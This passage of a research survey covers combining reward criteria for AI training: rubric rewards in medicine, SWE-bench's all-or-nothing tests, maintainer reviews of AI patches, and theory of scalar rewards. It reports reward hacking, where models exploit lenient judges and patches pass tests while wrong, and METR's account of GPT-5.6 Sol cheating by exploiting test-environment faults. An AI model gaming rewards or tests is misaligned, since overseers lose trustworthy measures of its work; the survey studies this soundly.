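Imitation is a more serious alternative to ProRubric. The model trained to imitate RubricHub's answers scored about the same as ProRubric on coverage and nearly 30 points higher on appropriateness. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a test based on medical exams, where ProRubric's score hardly changed. Combining ProRubric with a mild KL penalty also looks promising, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum with the same penalty.

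Language models assigned all of these scores. On examples that physicians had labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with them was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched physicians on emergency referrals (0.65 for both) but did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No patients or doctors used the trained models, and the tests covered only single replies, although real consultations often depend on follow-up questions.

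Results differed in other fields. The researchers trained separate models for science, general dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the models' answers on four general criteria, including whether each answer put the main request first and avoided padding. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
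| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Regrouping the original criteria recovered the loss in dialogue and part of it in medicine. In science it barely helped, and only ProRubric's rewritten groups made a substantial difference. Science rubrics require steps such as deriving a threshold energy, and merely naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests. The science models had to add real content to score higher, but they added more than the questions called for. It is debatable whether the extra content made the answers worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the answers from models trained on the sum, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model's answers.

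Writing improved even under the weighted sum, and the paper gives no firm explanation. The science rubrics were also much shorter than the others, so four fields aren't enough to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form. Readers also don't always want concise answers. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards exhaustive surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9.

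### Missing criteria and weak judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that judges with a rubric preferred a trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. The paper attributes this to weak judges and incomplete rubrics, not to adding the scores together.

To study the judges, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the results. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members found unmet. With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

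The most common error, in about a third of cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. This matters for ProRubric, which replaces short criteria with long compound ones and relies on the judge to enforce every part. If the judge is lenient, a criterion meant to require every part could work more like partial credit.

The reversal occurred even with the strong judge. In medicine, panels with the rubric and panels without it both had a clear favourite on 432 questions. On 304 of these, the panels with the rubric preferred the trained model and those without it preferred the original. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

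Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contain. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or misleading. This is a problem of omission, which no combining rule can repair. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting. All their runs also used a weighted sum, so they couldn't have seen the effect of changing the combining rule.

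*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers its regrouping test as the answer to this diagnosis, but another of its experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, appropriateness rose by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from regrouping. Adding it to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, which makes up about 60% of the original loss. So missing criteria and the combining rule both seem to matter, and fixing one doesn't make the other unnecessary. (The new criterion asks for almost the same things as the physicians' criteria, so in these runs appropriateness is no longer a properly held-out measure.)

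Weak judging probably contributed as well. After training on the sum, coverage rose by 17.7 points when graded by Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, but by only 5.5 points when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model learning what that family of judges accepts. The paper doesn't report training with a stronger judge, so the size of this effect is unknown. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, switching to the strong judge reduced the decline in overall medical quality from 2.26 points to 0.95.

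### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the criteria and the weighted sum unchanged, but at every training step they remove a random share of each checklist, keeping at least three criteria. They score all the responses to a question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to look "well-organized", then earns a reward only some of the time.

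On average, dropout doesn't favour any criterion over another. If $f$ is the share dropped, the expected gap between a response's total and the group's mean is multiplied by $1-f$ for every response, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that common factor. But dropout does change the noise. A lead that depends on one heavily weighted criterion is unreliable, while a response that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead whichever criteria are dropped. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

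They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, also scored the answers on HealthBench's hardest questions. When no criteria were dropped, the 8B model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% with no criteria dropped and 30.1% with half of them dropped. On science questions, the averages were 50.4% with none dropped and 57.4% with half dropped. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none.

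Checklists often repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* keeps or drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. For the 8B model, block dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differ most did worse than no intervention, averaging 27.0% in medicine.

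Dropout mainly slows the decline. In medicine, the best scores were almost the same with dropout (31.5%) and without it (31.2%), so a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done about as well. Finding the peak normally requires an expensive second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, which compares the probability the policy assigns to rubric-guided answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. Most of the dropout results come from single runs, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

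Even with dropout, a response can still make up for a missed triage decision at any step by meeting whichever easy criteria remain. The stronger judge's score would hide this because it is also a weighted checklist score. Random dropping can also remove the triage criterion from the reward half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should always count, but they haven't tested this.

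## Software tests that return one pass or fail

A program is easier to check than medical advice because a computer can run the program and compare the result with the correct one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for coding models, works this way. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The model writes a *patch* (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests that will grade the patch.

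The tests come from the project itself. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' own fix, so they check the requested change. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. If $t_i$ is 1 when the patch passes test $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $F$ and $P$ are the two groups of tests, the patch scores

$$R = \prod_{i \in F} t_i \prod_{j \in P} t_j.$$

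This is a strict conjunction, and a model's result is the percentage of tasks on which it scores 1.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If the score were the share of tests passed, a patch that changed nothing would earn 51/52, or 98%. The FizzBuzz policy in the introduction got a nearly perfect average in much the same way. When every test must pass, the empty patch scores zero. Using this all-or-nothing score as a training reward can leave a weak model with nothing to learn from, but that matters less for a benchmark, which only measures performance.

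### Many kinds of zero

A failing patch may have missed the bug, fixed only part of it, or fixed all of it but broken something else. Jimenez and colleagues used the test logs to separate these outcomes. The table shows 1,078 patches by Claude 2, a 2023 model that was given the files the developers had edited in their own fix.

| Tests of the requested change | All existing behaviour intact | Some existing behaviour broken |
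|---|---|---|
| All passed | 110 | 26 |
| Some passed | 15 | 20 |
| None passed | 471 | 436 |

Only the 110 patches in the top left score 1. The other 968 score 0, although 471 of them had no effect that the tests could detect and 436 left the project worse off. Someone deciding whether to let the model edit a working program would want to know the size of each of these two groups, but the benchmark score doesn't distinguish them.

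Even the full test log doesn't explain why a model failed. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 three times each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI released in 2024 after developers screened the tasks. Of the 900 attempts, 243 failed, and the researchers diagnosed each failure by hand. The model chose a bad or incomplete strategy in 90 cases, misunderstood the problem in 71, and looked in the wrong part of the code in only 17. In another 40, the patch seemed correct but failed because it didn't match what the tests required.

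Two of Gemini's patches scored zero, although one was a working fix and the other was a mistake. In the first task, a web framework had to pass certain options on when it restarted Python. Gemini passed each option as two pieces of text, which Python accepts, but the test accepted only the developers' version, which joined them into one. In the second task, the person reporting a bug in a statistics library suggested a workaround that was mathematically wrong, and Gemini built it into the code.

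### Requirements that nobody tested

When a patch must pass every test, it can't make up for failing one by passing others. But a requirement that has no test still goes unchecked. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. These files are likely to be relevant to the issue, but they may not cover everything a patch can affect.

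Estimates of how many wrong patches pass the tests vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 12.75% of an early agent's patches were wrong but passed, and another in which an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three later systems were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and checking that the tests caught them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, moving it to fifth place.

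Each test added to a conjunction can catch more mistakes, but it also gives a correct patch another chance to fail. Suppose a task has nine tests of the requested change, which is about the average, and each one wrongly rejects 2% of correct patches. If these errors are independent, a correct patch passes all nine with probability $0.98^9 \approx 0.83$, so the conjunction rejects about one correct patch in six. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how Yu and colleagues dealt with this problem. Before reporting their results, they inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were tied to particular details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests.

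Most tests check that a program does what it should but not that it refuses to do what it shouldn't, so security often goes untested. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs for reassembling fragments of network data. All three passed every public test, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The protocol description given to the model included the rule needed to block the attacks, but the programs didn't implement it.

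Test feedback may even make security worse. When another model, MiniMax-2.5, wrote web software without tests, 25% of attacks succeeded, compared with 42% when it could repair its code until the tests passed. This is only weak evidence of a general effect, because it comes from one model and one protocol, and the figure was 25% again in a third set-up.

### Would the maintainers accept it?

The people who run an open-source project, its *maintainers*, decide whether to merge a patch. They care whether the patch passes the tests, but also whether its code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

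METR recruited four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason for them. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patches.

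Maintainers can disagree about whether code is good, so a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad. To estimate this noise, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

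The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. A simple 95% interval for the 68% baseline runs from about 55% to 81%. A raw rate of 34% would become 62% with a baseline of 55%, and 42% with a baseline of 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. There is probably still a gap, since the human patches did much better than the AI patches, but "half" is a rough figure.

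Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as a patch being too long or ignoring the project's standards. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem even though it had passed the tests for it.

These reasons also show how the patches improved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. A reader relying on the test score alone would overestimate how much more useful the newer model was, and the acceptance rate alone would hide almost all of the improvement.

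The agents in METR's study had one attempt at each task and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as human developers usually can. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. However, a maintainer could have recognized the human patches, which may have worked in their favour. The newest model in the study is now a year old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects progress to close gaps of this size quickly.

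### Correct solutions that fail

The tests discussed so far were too lenient, but tests can also be too strict. OpenAI tried to prevent this in SWE-bench Verified by having 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each one (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). OpenAI used their labels to discard 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the issue was too vague or the tests might reject valid solutions. In one of the original tasks, a patch could pass only if it produced a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

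The screening missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that didn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs, so models often fixed only the described bug and failed.

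The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked them because a strong model kept failing them, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16% of the full 500, but the audit did not check the other 362 tasks. METR's figure was much lower. Its maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 issues, but METR had not chosen those patches at random either.

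A model can also pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the issue never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. A higher score may therefore mean that a model writes better code or that it saw more of the answers in training.

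OpenAI stopped reporting its results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, then investigated those tasks and judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all 731). A separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

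"Broken" here covers tests that are too lenient as well as tests that are too strict. The engineers chose lenient tests as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose them for 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70% from sound tasks, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% pass rate that leading models had reached must come from broken ones.

OpenAI conducted both audits on benchmarks it used to measure its own products, and a finding that the tests reject correct answers makes its models look better. But OpenAI also reported unflattering evidence that its models had memorized answers, and other researchers have found similar flaws in the tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) developed a separate check for tests that require more than the issue specifies, and flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

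| Estimated time for a human to fix | Tasks flagged | Solved by top 30 agents, flagged | Solved by top 30 agents, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The hardest tasks are also the most likely to have unfair tests. Some of the decline in agents' scores on tasks of more than an hour seems to come from these tests, so the scores alone don't show that agents can't handle long tasks. The check is imperfect. It changed the verdict on about 72% of the patches it regraded on flagged tasks, but also on 32% of those in a control group.

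### Three time horizons for one model

Some conditions concern how a model completes a task. METR summarizes a model's ability with its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half of the time. This number depends heavily on what counts as completing a task. When METR applied the method to its maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. (METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones, because most SWE-bench tasks are short.)

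In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on METR's own set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. METR's estimate of the model's performance depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

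| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose a model tries a task ten times. It succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and gets the right result by cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If this happens on many of the longest tasks, the choice of rule can change the horizon a lot even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

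METR normally counts cheating as failure, so a model passes only if it finishes the task and does so honestly. This is sensible for anyone who wants to use the model's work, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overestimate that ability. Discarding the attempts avoids counting them either way, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

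METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. All three also depend on METR detecting the cheating, since an undetected case counts as an honest success. METR instead judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capability from other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

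### Reporting the outcomes separately

SWE-bench's software already records the result of every test, so a developer could easily publish the usual score along with the six outcomes that Jimenez and colleagues counted. Readers could then see whether a new model breaks working code less often, even if it solves no more tasks. Similarly, METR's readers would learn more from the shares of honest successes, honest failures and detected cheating at each task length than from any one of the three time horizons. With those shares, a company choosing a coding assistant and a regulator worried about dangerous abilities could each apply the scoring rule that suits their purpose.

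Other information requires new checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) first tests whether a patch works and then examines its security at separate levels. It labels patches that pass the first stage and fail the second "silent failure candidates". In one case, an agent had added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. A single score would have counted this patch as a success if it covered only the functional tests, or as an ordinary failure if it also required security. With the separate category, the researchers knew which patches to read by hand.

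*SecProbe* (2026), which tests how well agents repair security flaws, reports a review of the patches alongside its pass rate. Two judges rated the patches for all 353 tasks, and a human expert reviewed those whose ratings differed by more than 20 points. Experts found that 8 of the 100 patches that passed the tests were incomplete repairs. The true number may be higher, because experts reviewed only 41 patches in total. Checking only disputed patches reduces the experts' work, but it misses any bad patch that both judges rate highly.

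## Whether one number can represent several conditions

A benchmark can report its outcomes separately, but a training algorithm must select which behaviours to reinforce, usually by comparing single numbers. A reward can be one number (*scalar*) or a list of scores (*vector-valued*). Researchers disagree about whether a scalar reward is good enough.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximization of reward. Their main argument is that maximizing even a simple reward takes many abilities in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. AlphaZero, a program rewarded only for winning at Go, learned openings, local fights and safe play when ahead,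 which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. They add that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they regard multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalize.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that real tasks normally have conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum can't produce every trade-off a designer might want. They also reverse the claim about generality, arguing that a method for lists also handles scalars, since a scalar is a list with one entry, while a method for scalars may not handle lists.

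Natural selection is probably the best answer to Vamplew and colleagues. It optimizes only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. A system trained on one number might likewise develop its own internal list of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues accept this possibility, but think designing the list directly is more practical than finding a single reward that captures everything of interest and hoping the system works out the rest.

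Vamplew and colleagues also worry about what a system that maximizes a single reward might do. Silver and colleagues imagine a system that earns a point for every round pebble it collects and eventually builds a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses all available resources to make paperclips.

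The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximizing one reward could produce many abilities. They distinguish this from the older reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of their co-authors, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a scalar reward. The reward hypothesis matters more for this section's question, because an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could be extremely capable and still violate conditions its designer cared about. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal.

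### Storing a profile in one number

In one sense, a number represents several conditions if someone can work out the reward profile from it. The 4-2-1 weights for correctness, format and brevity make this possible when each condition is either met or not met. A total of 5, for example, can only mean a correct, short answer in the wrong format.

But training uses the number to rank answers, and these weights impose a strict priority. Correctness counts for more than format and brevity together, and format counts for more than brevity. Other weights can also give every profile its own total but rank answers badly. For example, weights of 6, 5 and 3 give totals of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14, but a wrong answer that is neat and short scores 8 and beats a correct answer with neither quality, which scores 6.

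Averaging scores across answers again hides which conditions were met. Under the 4-2-1 weights, a policy averages 4 if its answers are always correct but never neat or short. A policy also averages 4 if half its answers are perfect (7 points) and the other half are wrong and untidy but short (1 point).

With graded scores, a bonus can also outweigh a difference in accuracy, as the capped retrieval bonus in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* sometimes does. Before choosing the cap, the researchers tested several values on saved attempts and measured how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers.

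Vamplew and colleagues state that no scalar can represent a strict priority, which is true if the scores can take any value in a range. Suppose brevity matters only as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers. At each level of correctness, a short answer needs a higher number than a long one, which leaves a gap on the number line that no other level can use. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains, but there are more levels of correctness than fractions, so the levels can't all have their own gap. But if scores come in steps of 0.01, any weight above 100 on correctness preserves the priority for single answers.

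### Behaviours that no weighted sum picks

Suppose a developer scores explanations for accuracy and clarity, and three policies are available. One always gets (1,0), one always gets (0,1), and a balanced one always gets (0.45,0.45). If accuracy has weight $w$ and clarity $1-w$, their rewards are

$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.45.$$

Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two conditions, and we rank them by a weighted sum with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The first two policies get totals of $w$ and $1-w$. One of these is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy, with a total of 0.45, never wins. Ranking by the lower of the two scores favors the balanced policy, 0.45 to 0. If it had scored (0.55, 0.55), the weighted sum would also pick it for any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55.

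None of the three policies beats another on both conditions, so all three are on the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved on one condition without a loss on another. The balanced policy lies in a concave part of this front, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that a linear weighting can't rank such options highest.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the developer wants. A fourth policy could copy the first or the second policy with equal probability on each question.

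| Policy | Average scores | Equal-weight average | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accurate, never clear | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always clear, never accurate | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The coin toss beats the balanced policy on both average accuracy and average clarity, so a developer who cares only about averages loses nothing by choosing it. But each of its answers is either inaccurate or unclear, so a developer who wants every reader to get a usable answer should prefer the balanced policy. To express that preference, the reward has to take the lower of each answer's two scores before averaging across answers.

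### Separate and joint success rates

Reporting the two averages separately still hides how often an answer meets both conditions. Suppose one policy meets both conditions on half of its answers and neither on the rest, while another meets only the first condition on half of its answers and only the second on the rest. Both policies meet each condition 50% of the time. Any weighted sum therefore gives them the same average reward, as does any other formula that uses only the two averages, even though only the first policy ever gives a fully satisfactory answer.

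In general, if a policy meets one condition at rate $a$ and another at rate $b$, the *joint rate*, the share of answers that meet both, satisfies

$$\max(0,\, a+b-1) \;\le\; \text{joint rate} \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

If a policy meets each of two conditions on 90% of its answers, it must meet both on between 80% and 90% of them. That range is narrow, but it widens as conditions are added. A policy that meets each of ten conditions 95% of the time could meet all ten on anywhere from 50% to 95% of its answers, or about 60% if the failures were independent.

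The developer can find the joint rate by checking all the conditions on each answer and recording the results together. SWE-bench does this by requiring a single patch to pass every test.

### What a step-by-step reward can express

Reinforcement learning also covers tasks with many steps, where the reward usually arrives a little at a time. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of situations and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

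One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the policy must use each action once. Imagine a kitchen robot that has to serve one fish course and one meat course, in either order. Let $f_1$ and $m_1$ be the rewards for serving fish or meat first, and $f_2$ and $m_2$ the rewards for serving them second. Then

$$(f_1 + f_2) + (m_1 + m_2) = (f_1 + m_2) + (m_1 + f_2).$$

The right side is the combined reward of the two acceptable menus, and the left side is the combined reward of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable menus earn the same total, at least one unacceptable menu must earn as much or more, so no choice of the four rewards can make only the acceptable menus best.

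The obstacle is the lack of memory. If the robot's description of its situation includes the first course, the reward can depend on whether the second differs from it. A judge who scores the menu after both courses can also give 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Chatbot graders usually read the whole answer, so this limit matters less for them.

A designer can also score each condition separately. One reward can count fish courses and another meat courses, and the designer can require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a suitable list of Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same situation).

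Abel and colleagues don't claim that most tasks are impossible to express. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a finite environment or reports that none exists. To use it, however, the designer has to know the environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more general result about combining rewards. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s expected total from reward $i$, with later rewards discounted. Suppose a designer ranks all policies in an environment by a rule that uses only $J_1, \dots, J_k$. If some single Markov reward gives the same ranking in that environment, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$.

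This rules out several natural rules, apart from degenerate cases:

- ranking policies on the most important reward and using the others only to break ties;
- preferring the policy whose lowest average is highest;
- counting how many averages reach their thresholds;
- maximizing one average while keeping another above a limit.

A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If we plot those frequencies as coordinates, policies with equal average reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces. Policies with an equal minimum of two average rewards lie on surfaces that bend where the lower one changes from one reward to the other, and no linear function can match those surfaces.

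The theorem applies only when the reward must rank *all* policies correctly. If the designer only needs one particular deterministic policy to rank highest, a suitable Markov reward always exists. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

The theorem also covers only rules based on separate averages. A gate or conjunction combines the scores of a single answer *before* averaging, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. For example, a program can compute $r_1r_2$ for each answer and use the product as an ordinary reward. The theorem does rule out a fixed reward that ranks policies the way a limit on average harm would. Consistent with this, Safe RLHF keeps adjusting its weight on harm during training.

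A cautious designer might prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent such preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that a *Markov* reward generally can't reproduce the standard formulas for risk aversion if a reward loses at most half its value with each step of delay. This limits Silver and colleagues' claim but doesn't refute it, because they allow the reward to depend on the whole history.

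### The axioms behind a single reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a designer's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. It states five axioms about preferences between *lotteries*, each of which assigns known probabilities to various histories.

1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
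2. *Transitivity.* A designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.
4. *Continuity.* If B is between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step $t$ before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which is between 0 and 1.

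The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, and they guarantee that a single number can represent the value of each complete history. The fifth allows that number to be split into rewards for individual steps. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the current step, such that

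$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. The kitchen robot's task violates the fifth axiom, because serving fish first reverses the preference between fish and meat for the next course.

A requirement to meet every condition is compatible with the first four axioms. The designer can assign 1 to histories that meet all the conditions and 0 to the rest, then prefer the lottery more likely to produce a history scored 1. Difficulties arise when the requirement concerns risks or averages.

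For example, a designer might refuse to accept any extra risk of a crash for a faster trip. This designer ranks a fast, safe trip above a slow, safe one, and both above a crash. Continuity requires that some gamble between the fast trip and the crash be exactly as good as the slow trip. The chance of a crash in that gamble is the break-even probability that Knox and colleagues calculated for driving rewards. No such gamble exists for this designer, because any chance of a crash makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of a crash it is better.

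Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the most helpful chatbot whose average harm is at most 0.1. Chatbot A averages 5 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, while chatbot B averages 10 and 0.2. B exceeds the limit, so the designer chooses A. Now suppose both chatbots refuse a random half of requests, and refusals score 0 on both measures. A's averages become 2.5 and 0, and B's become 5 and 0.1. B now meets the limit and is more helpful, so the designer chooses B instead.

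A designer could take this reversal as a reason to reconsider the limit or to reject the axiom. Bowling and colleagues identify the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds, but neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis itself.

Completeness is also debatable. Some philosophers think there is no way to compare justice and mercy, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

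### Hackable rewards

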